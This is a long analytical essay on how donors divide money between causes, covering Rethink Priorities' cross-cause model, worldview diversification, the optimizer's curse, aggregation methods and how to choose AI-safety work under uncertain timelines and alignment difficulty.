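According to the same commenter, the split that Rethink Priorities adopted on 18 May 2026 gave 46% of donations to animal welfare. The other 54% went to the remaining five funds, including the one for AI. The split assumes a total budget of $200 million. The first payout, which Rethink Priorities put at more than $700,000, followed the split recommended at the time. Later changes to the model may change the shares.

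Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share that animals receive to their vast numbers, the low cost at which some projects help many of them, and results that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. It says AI doesn't get everything because many AI projects are speculative, people need help now, and even a little risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours spreading the money.

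The last of these is true only for some kinds of risk aversion and some projects. In CURVE, a reliable project kept most of its value for donors who wanted to avoid unknown odds. In the walkthrough, the donor who distrusts the best results gives everything to GiveWell. The fund spreads its money because it combines worldviews that disagree.

Rethink Priorities says it is preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis but has not yet published one. It provisionally thinks that beliefs about animals, attitudes to risk and doubts about the far future matter at least as much as the cost-effectiveness estimates.

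### What could be wrong with the model

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, biology and nuclear war, and that "small changes in these shares can shift significant portions of the allocation". *Cross-Cause Fund*, its page presenting the split to donors, gives this as the reason Rethink Priorities is less confident about how to divide money among the three catastrophic-risk funds. The model is therefore least reliable for someone who already wants to reduce existential risk and is deciding between AI and pandemics.

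The model also assumes a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but later falls. Duffy said the team did this partly to keep the calculation manageable and partly to represent the field in a way that people working in it would consider fair. She called the assumption a weakness, since the risk might instead stay level or rise and fall repeatedly.

By a rough calculation, Thorstad's constant risk of 20% a century makes the future worth only four centuries, or about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> years of life for ten billion people. Even a fund that was certain to prevent extinction this century couldn't score much more than that, yet the model gives existential risk funds scores of around 10<sup>31</sup>. Existential risk work could still come first, because it would beat GiveWell's score of 20,024 if the same money lowered the risk by more than about five in a billion. But the comparison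 would then depend on what the grants achieve, rather than being decided in advance by the size of the future.

The cut-off at the 97.5th percentile is another judgement call, and Rethink Priorities says a different threshold would have produced different results. For the AI fund, the threshold could change whether the score is positive or negative, since the fund's gains and losses nearly cancel. The model also cannot distinguish a fund whose extra grants are less likely to succeed from one whose extra grants are more likely to backfire. It leaves out most interactions between grants too, although Rethink Priorities thinks these may matter most in AI, where several groups try to influence the same governments and one group's mistake can hurt the rest.

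The figures for animals and global health are estimates too. For cage-free campaigns, Duffy combined an outside evaluator's estimate with one from a charity that runs such campaigns, which had reported two hens freed per dollar. She multiplied that figure by 6 to 15 to account for hens that would otherwise have waited longer to be freed, then cut the result by 70% because recent campaigns probably achieve less per dollar. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar, with a range from 3.6 to 29. She called the 70% a rough guess and said other factors matter more to the final split. A threefold error would be small next to the effect of the assumptions about risk and the future.

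One commenter outside the organisation worried that the research team had mostly worked on animals and catastrophic risks, and that this would influence the project's subjective choices, of which there were perhaps hundreds. Davis disputed that description of the team. He also said he knew of no unbiased organisation in the effective altruism movement on this question, including his own, and that publishing the assumptions lets others find the errors. The first commenter also said he wouldn't model the world in 500 years at all, because people know so little about it. Another outside commenter pointed out that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use for feed, which could affect far more ants and termites than hens. The model leaves out such side effects for every cause, so its animal scores are less certain than they appear.

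### The assumptions in order

Without a published sensitivity analysis, any ranking of the assumptions is provisional. The ranking below relies on the examples above, most of which change one input at a time.

| Assumption | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How much unlikely large benefits count | From full weight to very little | AI, biosecurity and nuclear scores turn negative, and all the money moves to GiveWell |
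| Whether the far future counts | From a weight of 0.10 to none | The catastrophic-risk funds lose a lead of more than 10<sup>26</sup> over GiveWell |
| How much hens count | From 1–4% of a human to an average of 29% | Cage-free campaigns go from 4 to 59 times as good as malaria nets |
| How much good AI grants do compared with biosecurity grants | AI fund's score rises more than tenfold | AI replaces biosecurity as the top choice for a risk-neutral donor |
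| How much AI undermines other work | Discount rises from 40% to 90% | AI receives little more money |

Attitudes to risk matter most because they reverse the ranking in both models, whether or not the far future is counted. Ignoring the far future removes existential risk work's enormous lead but doesn't settle the ranking. In CURVE, which counted at most 180 years, existential risk work ranged from slightly worse than malaria nets to about 40 times better, excluding the projects Duffy considered implausible.

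The weight on animals comes third because its effect depends on the first two assumptions. It can't offset a score of 10<sup>31</sup>, but it can decide which cause ranks first if a donor sets aside the far future or distrusts the best results. The comparison between AI and biosecurity matters most to risk-neutral donors who count the far future, and a much smaller error would change the answer for them.

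## Whether to divide money between worldviews or concentrate it

Doubt about which option is better is not by itself a reason to split money between them. Suppose a donor with $10,000 believes that AI safety work is equally likely to save six lives with it or none, and that malaria nets would save two. Giving it all to AI work would save three lives on average. Every dollar moved to nets lowers that average, and an even split would bring it down to two and a half. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should therefore give everything to AI work, even though there is a 50% chance that this saves no one.

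Investors split their money largely because big losses can ruin them. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky noted that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. A funder can therefore accept a high chance of failure in return for a chance of doing a great deal of good.

This reasoning suits donors who are small relative to the field they fund. A gift of $10,000 doesn't fully fund the best AI projects, so its last dollar does about as much good as its first. Donors who want society as a whole to support a mix of causes can still give everything to the cause that others most neglect. Karnofsky didn't think it made sense to split a budget of $100 a year, or even $100,000.

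He did think a large foundation should split. There are several reasons for doing so, and they lead to quite different splits.

### Diminishing returns

Under what Karnofsky called worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy put significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. One of his main reasons was that each extra dollar does less good as a field receives more money. He guessed that for causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, returns would fall sharply once spending went well beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, so that ten times the money would do only about twice as much good.

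Suppose a foundation has $100 million and finds ten worldviews plausible. Spending $10 million on the causes that the best one favours does five units of good, and spending $10 million on the causes that any of the other nine favours does one unit. Spending all $100 million on the best worldview's causes does ten units. Dividing the money equally among the ten does 14, five from the best and nine from the rest.

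If returns diminish at the same rate whatever the size of the budget, the foundation does the most good by giving about 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, rather than splitting the money equally. This produces a total of 15.7 units. If the best worldview's grants were 100 times as good as the others, its share would rise to about 99%.

Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns don't justify splitting money when one worldview's grants are orders of magnitude better, and his example has a gap of that size. GiveWell estimated that its top charity saved a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen then had two years of life that were 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. The campaigns were 10,000 times as cost-effective as the charity if hens and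 people matter equally, 100 times if a hen matters a hundredth as much as a person, and worthless if hens don't matter.

He doesn't take such multiples at face value. After allowing for doubt about his whole method of estimating expected value, he tends to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He says this kind of uncertainty is difficult to model formally. Diminishing returns therefore support a broad split only for someone who shares his judgement that the worldviews are in the same ballpark.

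Rethink Priorities argues that people should put everything into one cause only if they are extremely sure of their moral judgements. That may be true of all the money that effective altruists give, but it isn't true of the donor with $10,000, who did best, on average, by concentrating despite being only 50% sure that AI work would save anyone.

### Risk aversion and fairness

Risk aversion gives a different split. Suppose a foundation can save 2,000 people for certain by spending $10 million on malaria nets, or have a 10% chance of saving 30,000 people by spending the same amount on AI work. AI work would save 3,000 people on average, so a risk-neutral foundation would choose it. A cautious foundation might score each outcome by the square root of the number of lives saved, so that saving four times as many people counts as only twice as good. It would do best by putting about 9% of the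 money into AI work and the rest into nets.

Other forms of risk aversion don't lead to a split. The donor in Rethink Priorities' walkthrough, for example, gives everything to GiveWell. A funder that cares about how well the world does overall, rather than about the outcome of its own grants, should be close to risk-neutral about $10 million, because that sum changes the overall outcome very little and other donors already fund other things. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk-neutral, so he didn't rely on risk aversion as a reason to split its money.

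He did appeal to fairness, asking readers to imagine people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will put some money into the causes that matter most to each of them, up to the point of diminishing returns. In the example of ten worldviews, a rich person who keeps this agreement does five units of good by their own standards instead of ten, and each of the other nine gets $10 million for their cause instead of nothing.

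This argument supports a similar stake for every worldview, even if one seems to have by far the highest expected value. But a foundation still has to decide which worldviews are plausible enough to receive a stake, and the argument provides no rule for that. It also treats a single funder's uncertainty like a disagreement between people. A funder who is unsure whether hens can suffer might reasonably see that as a question with an answer, rather than a dispute between two parties who both deserve a share.

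Coefficient Giving now relies mainly on a related argument. According to its *Worldview Diversification*, some worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters, so there may be no common scale on which to compare them. The organisation therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It admits that this view is controversial and that dividing money this way will not maximise impact by any single standard.

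### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Funders may also split their money because they distrust their own estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their illustration, which *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each is too high or too low by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. This average rises to 1.54 with ten such options and 2.51 with a hundred.

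The curse is worst for options with very uncertain estimates, because large errors are the most likely to make an option look best. This is a particular problem for AI work, because nobody has measured how much a grant reduces the risk.

The usual remedy is to start with a prior, an estimate of how good such options generally are, and to move away from it only as far as the evidence deserves. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, recommends choosing between options only after this adjustment. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that its author had co-written a paper with a similar solution a year after Smith and Winkler's. In the simplest case, the formula is

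adjusted estimate = prior average + weight × (estimate − prior average)

where the weight is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Suppose grants do five units of good on average, with a standard deviation of five. A health grant has an estimate of ten and a typical error of one, so its weight is 25/26 and its adjusted estimate is 9.8. An AI grant has an estimate of 30 but a typical error of 20, so its weight is only 25/425 and its adjusted estimate is 6.5. After the adjustment, the health grant is the better choice, although the AI grant's original estimate was three times as high.

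The result depends on the prior. If the true value of grants has a standard deviation of 20 instead of five, the AI grant's adjusted estimate is 17.5 and it ranks first again. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after finding an error in their simulation, but the general pattern still held that expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

In both versions of the example, all the money should still go to one grant. The optimizer's curse is a reason to lower the more uncertain estimates, which may change which grant is best, but it isn't a reason to split the money.

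Estimates for hens have fallen, as the curse would predict. Open Philanthropy estimated more than 200 hens per dollar in 2016, and Duffy estimated about ten in 2023. Not all of the fall is a correction, because the two calculations differ and campaigns had probably become less cost-effective by 2023.

Large mistakes about what worldviews are worth make splitting more attractive if returns also diminish. Karnofsky imagines that one unknown worldview of the ten is actually worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An equal split is sure to fund the 1,000-unit worldview, and does about 1,011 units of good. Putting all $100 million into the worldview that looks best does about 208 units on average, because there is only a 10% chance that it is the 1,000-unit one. But if ten times the money did ten times as much good, concentrating would average 1,040 units, slightly more than splitting.

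### Learning by working in a field

A foundation that works in several fields can also change direction more easily. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's views to change within ten years, and thought it would then be glad to have staff who already knew the causes it had come to favour. It could also advise donors who didn't share its best guess. In his 2025 letter, Berger writes that the organisation was finding more good grants to make partly because it had invested earlier in staff and new causes.

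This reason justifies a small investment in each field, whatever the total budget. Karnofsky found that having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three others who knew enough to give informed feedback, was hugely valuable, and that each further person usually added much less.

Dividing money among several long shots also makes it easier for a funder to judge its own record. If ten unrelated long shots each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so ten failures would be some evidence that the funder is choosing badly. A funder learns almost nothing from the failure of a single long shot. The benefit is smaller if the same staff choose all ten grants by the same reasoning, as Karnofsky acknowledges.

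### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed separate budgets, each with its own way of assessing grants, so an AI grant wouldn't have to beat a malaria grant on a common measure. It expected to recommend that at least half of its money go to improving the long-term future and about a tenth to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations.

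Coefficient Giving now uses four worldviews. One focuses on measurable gains in people's wellbeing, one on preventing global catastrophes, and one on scientific and technological progress, while the fourth includes animals. Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for dividing money between them, and says it might choose differently if it came to believe that one was overwhelmingly better.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and $65 million to biosecurity, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It also approved more than $400 million to help people and farm animals, according to *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). The AI safety and biosecurity commitments together are about equal to the amount for people and farm animals, though these figures don't account for all of its total of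 more than $1 billion.

Funding for both sides has grown since. In 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, about six times as much as in 2024. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had relayed an estimate that the original $175 million would be a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's budget. According to a reply in the forum thread *Eric Dalva’s quick takes*, Coefficient Giving now publishes only selected grants, which makes the exact shares hard for outsiders to work out.

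These increases reflect more than a change in how credible each worldview seems. Coefficient Giving says its AI staff found more projects worth funding and now expect transformative AI sooner. It also expects new donors in all its fields and wants organisations to be large enough to use those donors' money well.

Within its work on global health and wellbeing, it does use a common measure. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it says it lowered its standard for new grants, so that a health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for $100. It estimates that this standard equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell still required six times. Moving money to GiveWell should bring the two standards closer together, so that the same money does more good.

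Berger saw the larger commitment as a modest further form of worldview diversification, because GiveWell's grants are mostly safer and better supported by evidence. A colleague thought the comparison of funding standards had already taken this into account. Both could support the same grant, but their reasons would lead to different decisions if GiveWell's grants became less cost-effective than Coefficient Giving's own.

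### Three ways to combine worldviews

A funder who wants a more systematic approach than dividing money between worldviews "according to how credible each one is" needs an aggregation method, a rule for reaching one allocation from several worldviews.

The simplest way to divide the money is in credence-weighted shares. A funder with 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another spends 80% of the money on the option that ranks first under the first worldview and 20% on the option that ranks first under the second. The split doesn't depend on how much better the top option is, so a worldview under which AI work is a million times better than anything else gets no more money than one with the same credence under which it is slightly better.

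Maximising expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. The funder multiplies each option's score under each worldview by the credence in that worldview, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. This takes account of how much is at stake, but it requires a common unit. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update shows that the choice of unit can reverse the result even when the credences stay the same. Suppose a funder gives 10% credence to the view that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a person, and 90% to the view that it counts for nothing. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a person on average, which is enough to justify spending a great deal on chickens. If the unit is a chicken's life, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so people dominate the calculation.

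Bargaining treats each worldview as if it were held by a different person who could make deals with the others. For example, a foundation has $10 million to spend this year and $10 million next year. Ann cares about AI and thinks money spent this year does three times as much good as money spent next year. Ben cares about global health and thinks the year makes no difference. If $1 million spent next year counts as one unit of value for each of them, and each controls half the money in both years, Ann gets 20 units and Ben gets 10. If Ann instead takes $8.3 million this year and Ben takes everything else, Ann gets 25 units and Ben gets 11.7. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Multiplying all of Ann's values by a million wouldn't change the deal, so a worldview doesn't get more money just because its numbers are larger.

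A moral parliament is a version of the same idea. Each worldview gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the credence assigned to it, and the delegates negotiate and vote on the budget. The voting rule matters because a worldview with 51% of the delegates could take the whole budget under simple majority voting.

### The same credences, opposite allocations

Rethink Priorities' walkthrough applies the first two methods to the same $10 million. It assigns 20% credence to a risk-neutral worldview that counts the far future and 80% to an upside-sceptical one, which differs only in giving little weight to the best results. As before, Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund, ranks first under the risk-neutral worldview, and GiveWell's fund ranks first under the sceptical one.

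The published scores confirm that credence-weighted shares give GiveWell $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million, while expected choiceworthiness gives Sentinel Bio all $10 million.

| Fund | 20% of risk-neutral score | 80% of sceptical score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 2.24 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −0.41 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.83 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Nuclear | 2.22 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −0.42 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.80 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
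| AI | 0.22 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −21.68 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −21.46 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| GiveWell | 4,005 | 15,837 | 19,842 |

The AI fund's total would be positive only if credence in the risk-neutral worldview exceeded 96%, and even then the biosecurity fund would score higher.

Rethink Priorities says the 80% credence makes no practical difference because scores of around 10<sup>31</sup> overwhelm the sceptical worldview's scores of around 10<sup>4</sup>. The 10<sup>4</sup> figure is right for GiveWell, but the sceptical worldview gives Sentinel Bio −5.18 × 10<sup>29</sup>, which isn't negligible. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer as long as credence in the risk-neutral worldview is above 4.4%. Below that, Sentinel Bio's total becomes negative and all the money goes to GiveWell.

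The choice of allocation method can matter more than the credences. If money is divided in proportion to credence, raising the credence in the risk-neutral worldview from 20% to 80% would move $6 million to Sentinel Bio. Keeping that credence at 20% and switching to expected choiceworthiness would move $8 million to Sentinel Bio.

Shares are not necessarily a fair compromise here either. Someone who held the sceptical worldview would think the $2 million for biosecurity did vastly more harm than the $8 million for GiveWell did good, and would give up their entire share to stop the biosecurity grant. The other side values GiveWell's work at almost nothing compared with preventing extinction, so bargaining would help little and the two sides would probably fall back on the same 80/20 split. A parliament that decided by majority vote would give everything to GiveWell.

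The walkthrough also applies credence-weighted shares to $100 million, with 70% credence in the risk-neutral worldview and 30% in the sceptical one. Sentinel Bio gets $40 million, the nuclear fund $30 million and GiveWell $30 million. The nuclear fund gets its share because of diminishing returns, while GiveWell gets money only because the method reserves 30% for the sceptical worldview. Under expected choiceworthiness, Sentinel Bio and the nuclear fund would still divide the money, but GiveWell would get nothing.

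The AI fund gets nothing in any of these examples. Dividing money between worldviews funds a cause only if it ranks first under at least one of them, or close enough to first to receive money once returns to the top cause diminish. A donor who hedges because AI might be the greatest danger could therefore still give nothing to AI work.

Rethink Priorities combines several methods for its own fund. The current version of its model uses six, gives each a credence, and averages the allocations they recommend. It says that no single method should receive more than 50%. If credence-weighted shares and expected choiceworthiness each had 50% in the $10 million example, Sentinel Bio would get $6 million. Averaging avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but it is itself a version of credence-weighted shares, so someone who thinks that method is wrong could object to the average too.

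### Paying to find out

A funder can sometimes pay for research that shows which assumption is right instead of hedging. Suppose a foundation has $100 million. Each $1 million of health grants does one unit of good, and each $1 million of AI grants is equally likely to do three units or none. Spending everything on AI does 150 units of good on average, and an even split does 125. If the foundation could first learn how much good AI grants do, it would choose AI half the time and health the other half, for an average of 200. It could spend up to $25 million on research that settled the question and still do at least as much good on average as it would without the research.

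Imperfect research is worth far less. A study that gives the right answer 70% of the time raises the average only from 150 to 155 units, so it is worth about $3 million. If the study is right 60% of the time, it is worth nothing. Even after a discouraging result, AI grants would have a 40% chance of doing three units of good, or 1.2 on average, so the foundation would fund them whatever the study found.

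Research may be unable to settle some of the assumptions that matter most. Open Philanthropy published an extensive report on which beings matter morally, but its author wasn't comfortable publishing even rough guesses at how much different animals count. On AI risk, the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study expected even one of their best test questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

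Research looks more useful for comparing AI and biosecurity grants. By Rethink Priorities' figures, a risk-neutral donor would favor the AI fund over Sentinel Bio if the AI fund's best results were 37% more valuable than estimated. A study of how often past AI grants helped or backfired might not settle which is better, but it could easily change the estimates by that much.

Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of the effective altruism movement's effort on setting priorities in 2025 went into comparing projects across causes. When Rethink Priorities launched its fund, one commenter argued for reducing the main uncertainties before acting on best guesses about them. Duffy replied that the model didn't yet include research as something to fund, but that future versions might.

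Waiting for research can also mean losing good opportunities. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it would rather act on what it knows and correct its course later than let uncertainty hold it back. A funder can do that and still pay for research, as long as it doesn't commit the whole budget before the results arrive. In the invented example, suppose the foundation could get a perfect answer for $5 million after a year, but had to spend $30 million now to keep AI organisations going. It could then spend the remaining $65 million on the better option, and would do 175 units of good on average, compared with 150 if it spent everything on AI at once.

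## Choosing AI work that holds up under different assumptions

A donor who has chosen AI over malaria nets still has to choose between AI projects, whose value depends on further assumptions. Training students does little good if very capable AI arrives before they graduate. Even a perfect alignment method won't stop a terrorist from using an obedient system to design a virus.

| Question | One answer, with work that suits it | The opposite answer, with work that suits it |
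|---|---|---|
| When will very capable AI arrive? | Early: detailed plans that use existing techniques | Late: new research fields, outreach to students, support for junior politicians |
| How hard is alignment? | Easy: persuading companies to use known methods | Hard: an international halt, new theories of alignment |
| What causes the catastrophe? | Misaligned AI: monitoring and containing AI systems | People misusing AI: guarding dangerous materials and computer networks |
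| How do people lose control? | Suddenly: plans for shutting systems down in an emergency | Gradually: protecting jobs, elections and a free press |

Most of the examples for early and late arrival come from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. When AI arrives is also connected to how fast it then improves. Forethought expects AI that arrives late to improve more slowly once it can do AI research by itself, which would give institutions more warning. A donor who starts to expect AI later should therefore probably worry less about a sudden loss of control.

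### Regret and robust plans

Suppose three projects cost the same, and a donor scores how much good each would do if AI arrives early and if it arrives late. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work suited to early arrival | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Work suited to late arrival | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Flexible work | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected score is 1 + 9p for work suited to early arrival and 10 − 9p for work suited to late arrival. Flexible work always scores 7, which is the highest of the three when p is between one third and two thirds. When p is 50%, each specialised project has an expected score of only 5.5. Splitting the money evenly between them also scores 5.5, so it is a worse hedge than funding flexible work.

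Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same future. Work suited to early arrival scores 1 if AI comes late, when the donor could have scored 10 with other work, so its largest regret is 9. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is flexible work. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it may appeal to people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, don't trust forecasts of AI catastrophe.

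But this rule ignores probabilities, so a donor who was 99% sure that AI would arrive early would still choose flexible work, and would give up nearly three points on average. The result can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose the donor adds a gamble that scores 20 if AI arrives early and −10 if it arrives late. The largest regret for flexible work rises to 13, while for work suited to early arrival it rises only to 10. The rule now favours work suited to early arrival, although the donor has learned nothing new about either project.

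Robert Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The method uses regret as part of a longer process. Analysts take a plan, such as one for a city's water supply, and run it through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails, change the plan, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does well enough across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

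Analysts applying this process to the three AI projects would check whether flexible work really scores 7 in both cases. If it scores 5 in both, an even split between the specialised projects is better. Analysts would also look for missing futures. Suppose AI arrives early and the flexible work has made it more dangerous, so that this work scores −5 while work suited to early arrival still scores 10. Flexible work then has the largest regret of the three projects, at 15.

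### How far ahead to plan

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI, rather than ask whether it will come early or late. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but he gives only an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

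He warns against using this uncertainty as permission to pick a convenient date. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't ignore the danger just because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because only crude responses may be left by the time the date is clear.

Even people known for expecting AI early allow for a wide range of dates. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that it arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. If "early" means before the current term ends, work suited to late AI scores 7.5 on the invented scores and flexible work scores 7. If it means before the next term ends, the probability of early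 AI is 63% and flexible work scores highest. A donor therefore has to define "early" by how long the project needs.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so writing a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He thinks governments and universities should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects such as founding a research field.

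A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts much of this but argues that most people should still focus on the possibility that AI arrives early. Its writer estimates about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The writer also thinks each person has more influence if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will have changed less, and the danger will be greater.

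If projects have more influence when AI arrives early, the comparison changes even if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose every project does twice as much good if AI arrives early. Flexible work is then best when the probability of early AI is between 20% and 50%, instead of between one third and two thirds. A donor who puts that probability at 50%, like the writer of the reply, would find flexible and early-suited work equally good.

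The reply also claims that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. If early-arrival work scored 5 instead of 1 when AI came late, and the other original scores didn't change, flexible work would be best only if the chance of early arrival were between 33% and 40%. Whether work stays useful under a different timeline may matter more than exactly when AI arrives. For example, a team that learns to test today's models can later test different ones, but a plan written around today's leading companies may be useless in 2040.

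Work designed for AI arriving early can also do harm. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Broad Timelines* objects that Anthropic and others use the possibility that AI is coming soon to justify building it first, which speeds up the technology. The comment is an opinion about their reasoning and doesn't measure any effect. But if it is right, some work that scores 1 when AI would otherwise have come late should score below zero.

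Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and suggests that different people should focus on different scenarios. Researchers who can start at once may do most to prevent an AI takeover if automation comes by 2027, because they are scarce and the risk is high. Funders may do more if it comes around 2035, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a couple of years. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight years to 2035, although other people would probably also be doing more about the problem by then.

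Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Forethought's two estimators put the value of a future without takeover 30–50% higher for 2035 than for 2027. On that basis, lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Both estimators thought a sudden transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They call their figures guesses and say they could have put 2027 ahead if they had repeated the exercise on another day. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing a dictatorship, they tentatively favour planning for 2045, because people are more likely to have avoided a takeover in that case.

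*Enough about AI timelines*, another forum post, argues that most new forecasts shouldn't affect anyone who has a strong project. On the original scores, flexible work is best whether the probability of early arrival is 40% or 60%, so moving between those estimates doesn't change the choice, but moving from 60% to 70% does.

### Policies that help either way

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They doubt that a compromise between worldviews would achieve this, because a policy halfway between restricting powerful AI and making it widely available could expose people to both superintelligence and concentrated power.

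They prefer resilience, and sort its policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- direct precautions, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading power, by promoting competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

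They call the first three groups "no regret" policies that help whatever happens with AI. They recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously, while staying ready to change course, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

A "no regret" policy here is one that does some good in every case. It can still cause regret in the table's sense if the same money could have done more elsewhere. Flexible work never scores below 7, but a donor who funds it always ends up three points short of the best option. A government that uses its limited time on AI literacy may have less left for negotiating a treaty, which matters a great deal if only a treaty would have worked.

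Some measures that look useful on any timeline also speed up AI. New chip factories and power stations create jobs and make a country less dependent on imports, but they also let companies train larger models sooner. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections are safer choices because they give people information about AI without making it much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor include encouraging defenders to use AI among the direct precautions, but it is less clear whether this is a safer choice. It can help a hospital find weaknesses in its network before criminals do, but it also brings AI companies more customers.

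A policy meant to suit many futures can still rely on assumptions of its own. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governments to build capacity for a broad range of AI scenarios, lists some of its assumptions, including that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will inevitably be needed. Someone who thinks AI will stall for fifty years could accept the reasoning and still consider the new agencies a waste.

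### If alignment is very hard

Resilience looks much weaker to people who expect alignment to fail without a long delay. In 2023 MIRI began to focus on an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It kept a portfolio of research, but had become more doubtful that alignment work would succeed in time unless policy delayed AI. Harms calls a global ban MIRI's greatest hope, because it could give alignment research time to catch up. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares may think some current work is wasteful or dangerous.

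On this view, a project that slightly improves today's safety methods isn't flexible. It helps if alignment is easy, but if alignment is very hard, it either achieves nothing or reassures a company that should have stopped. A mixed portfolio of such projects adds ways to succeed if alignment is easy, but it still fails if alignment is very hard.

Whether a mixed portfolio fails depends on how its parts work together. Suppose that in the hard case people survive only if they achieve both a halt and an alignment breakthrough. Neither has any chance without funding, and each $10 million a foundation spends on one adds one percentage point to its chance. If the foundation has $100 million, spending it all on one leaves no chance of achieving both, so it needs to fund a mix. An even split gives each a 5% chance, and gives a 0.25% chance of achieving both if the two are independent.

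Now suppose that a campaign for a halt achieves nothing unless it receives at least $80 million. An even split would then be worthless. The best choice would be $80 million for the halt and $20 million for research, which gives 8% × 2%, or 0.16%. The argument against spreading money is strongest when the crucial work has a high minimum cost. MIRI's mix of policy, public communication and research is consistent with the view that these efforts depend on one another.

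Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks too much work goes into solving alignment and too little into lengthening timelines, which would help most if AI would otherwise arrive soon. The commenter adds that many people study other AI problems, such as how to share power, without asking how anyone would solve them in a few years, and thinks the best answer is a pause.

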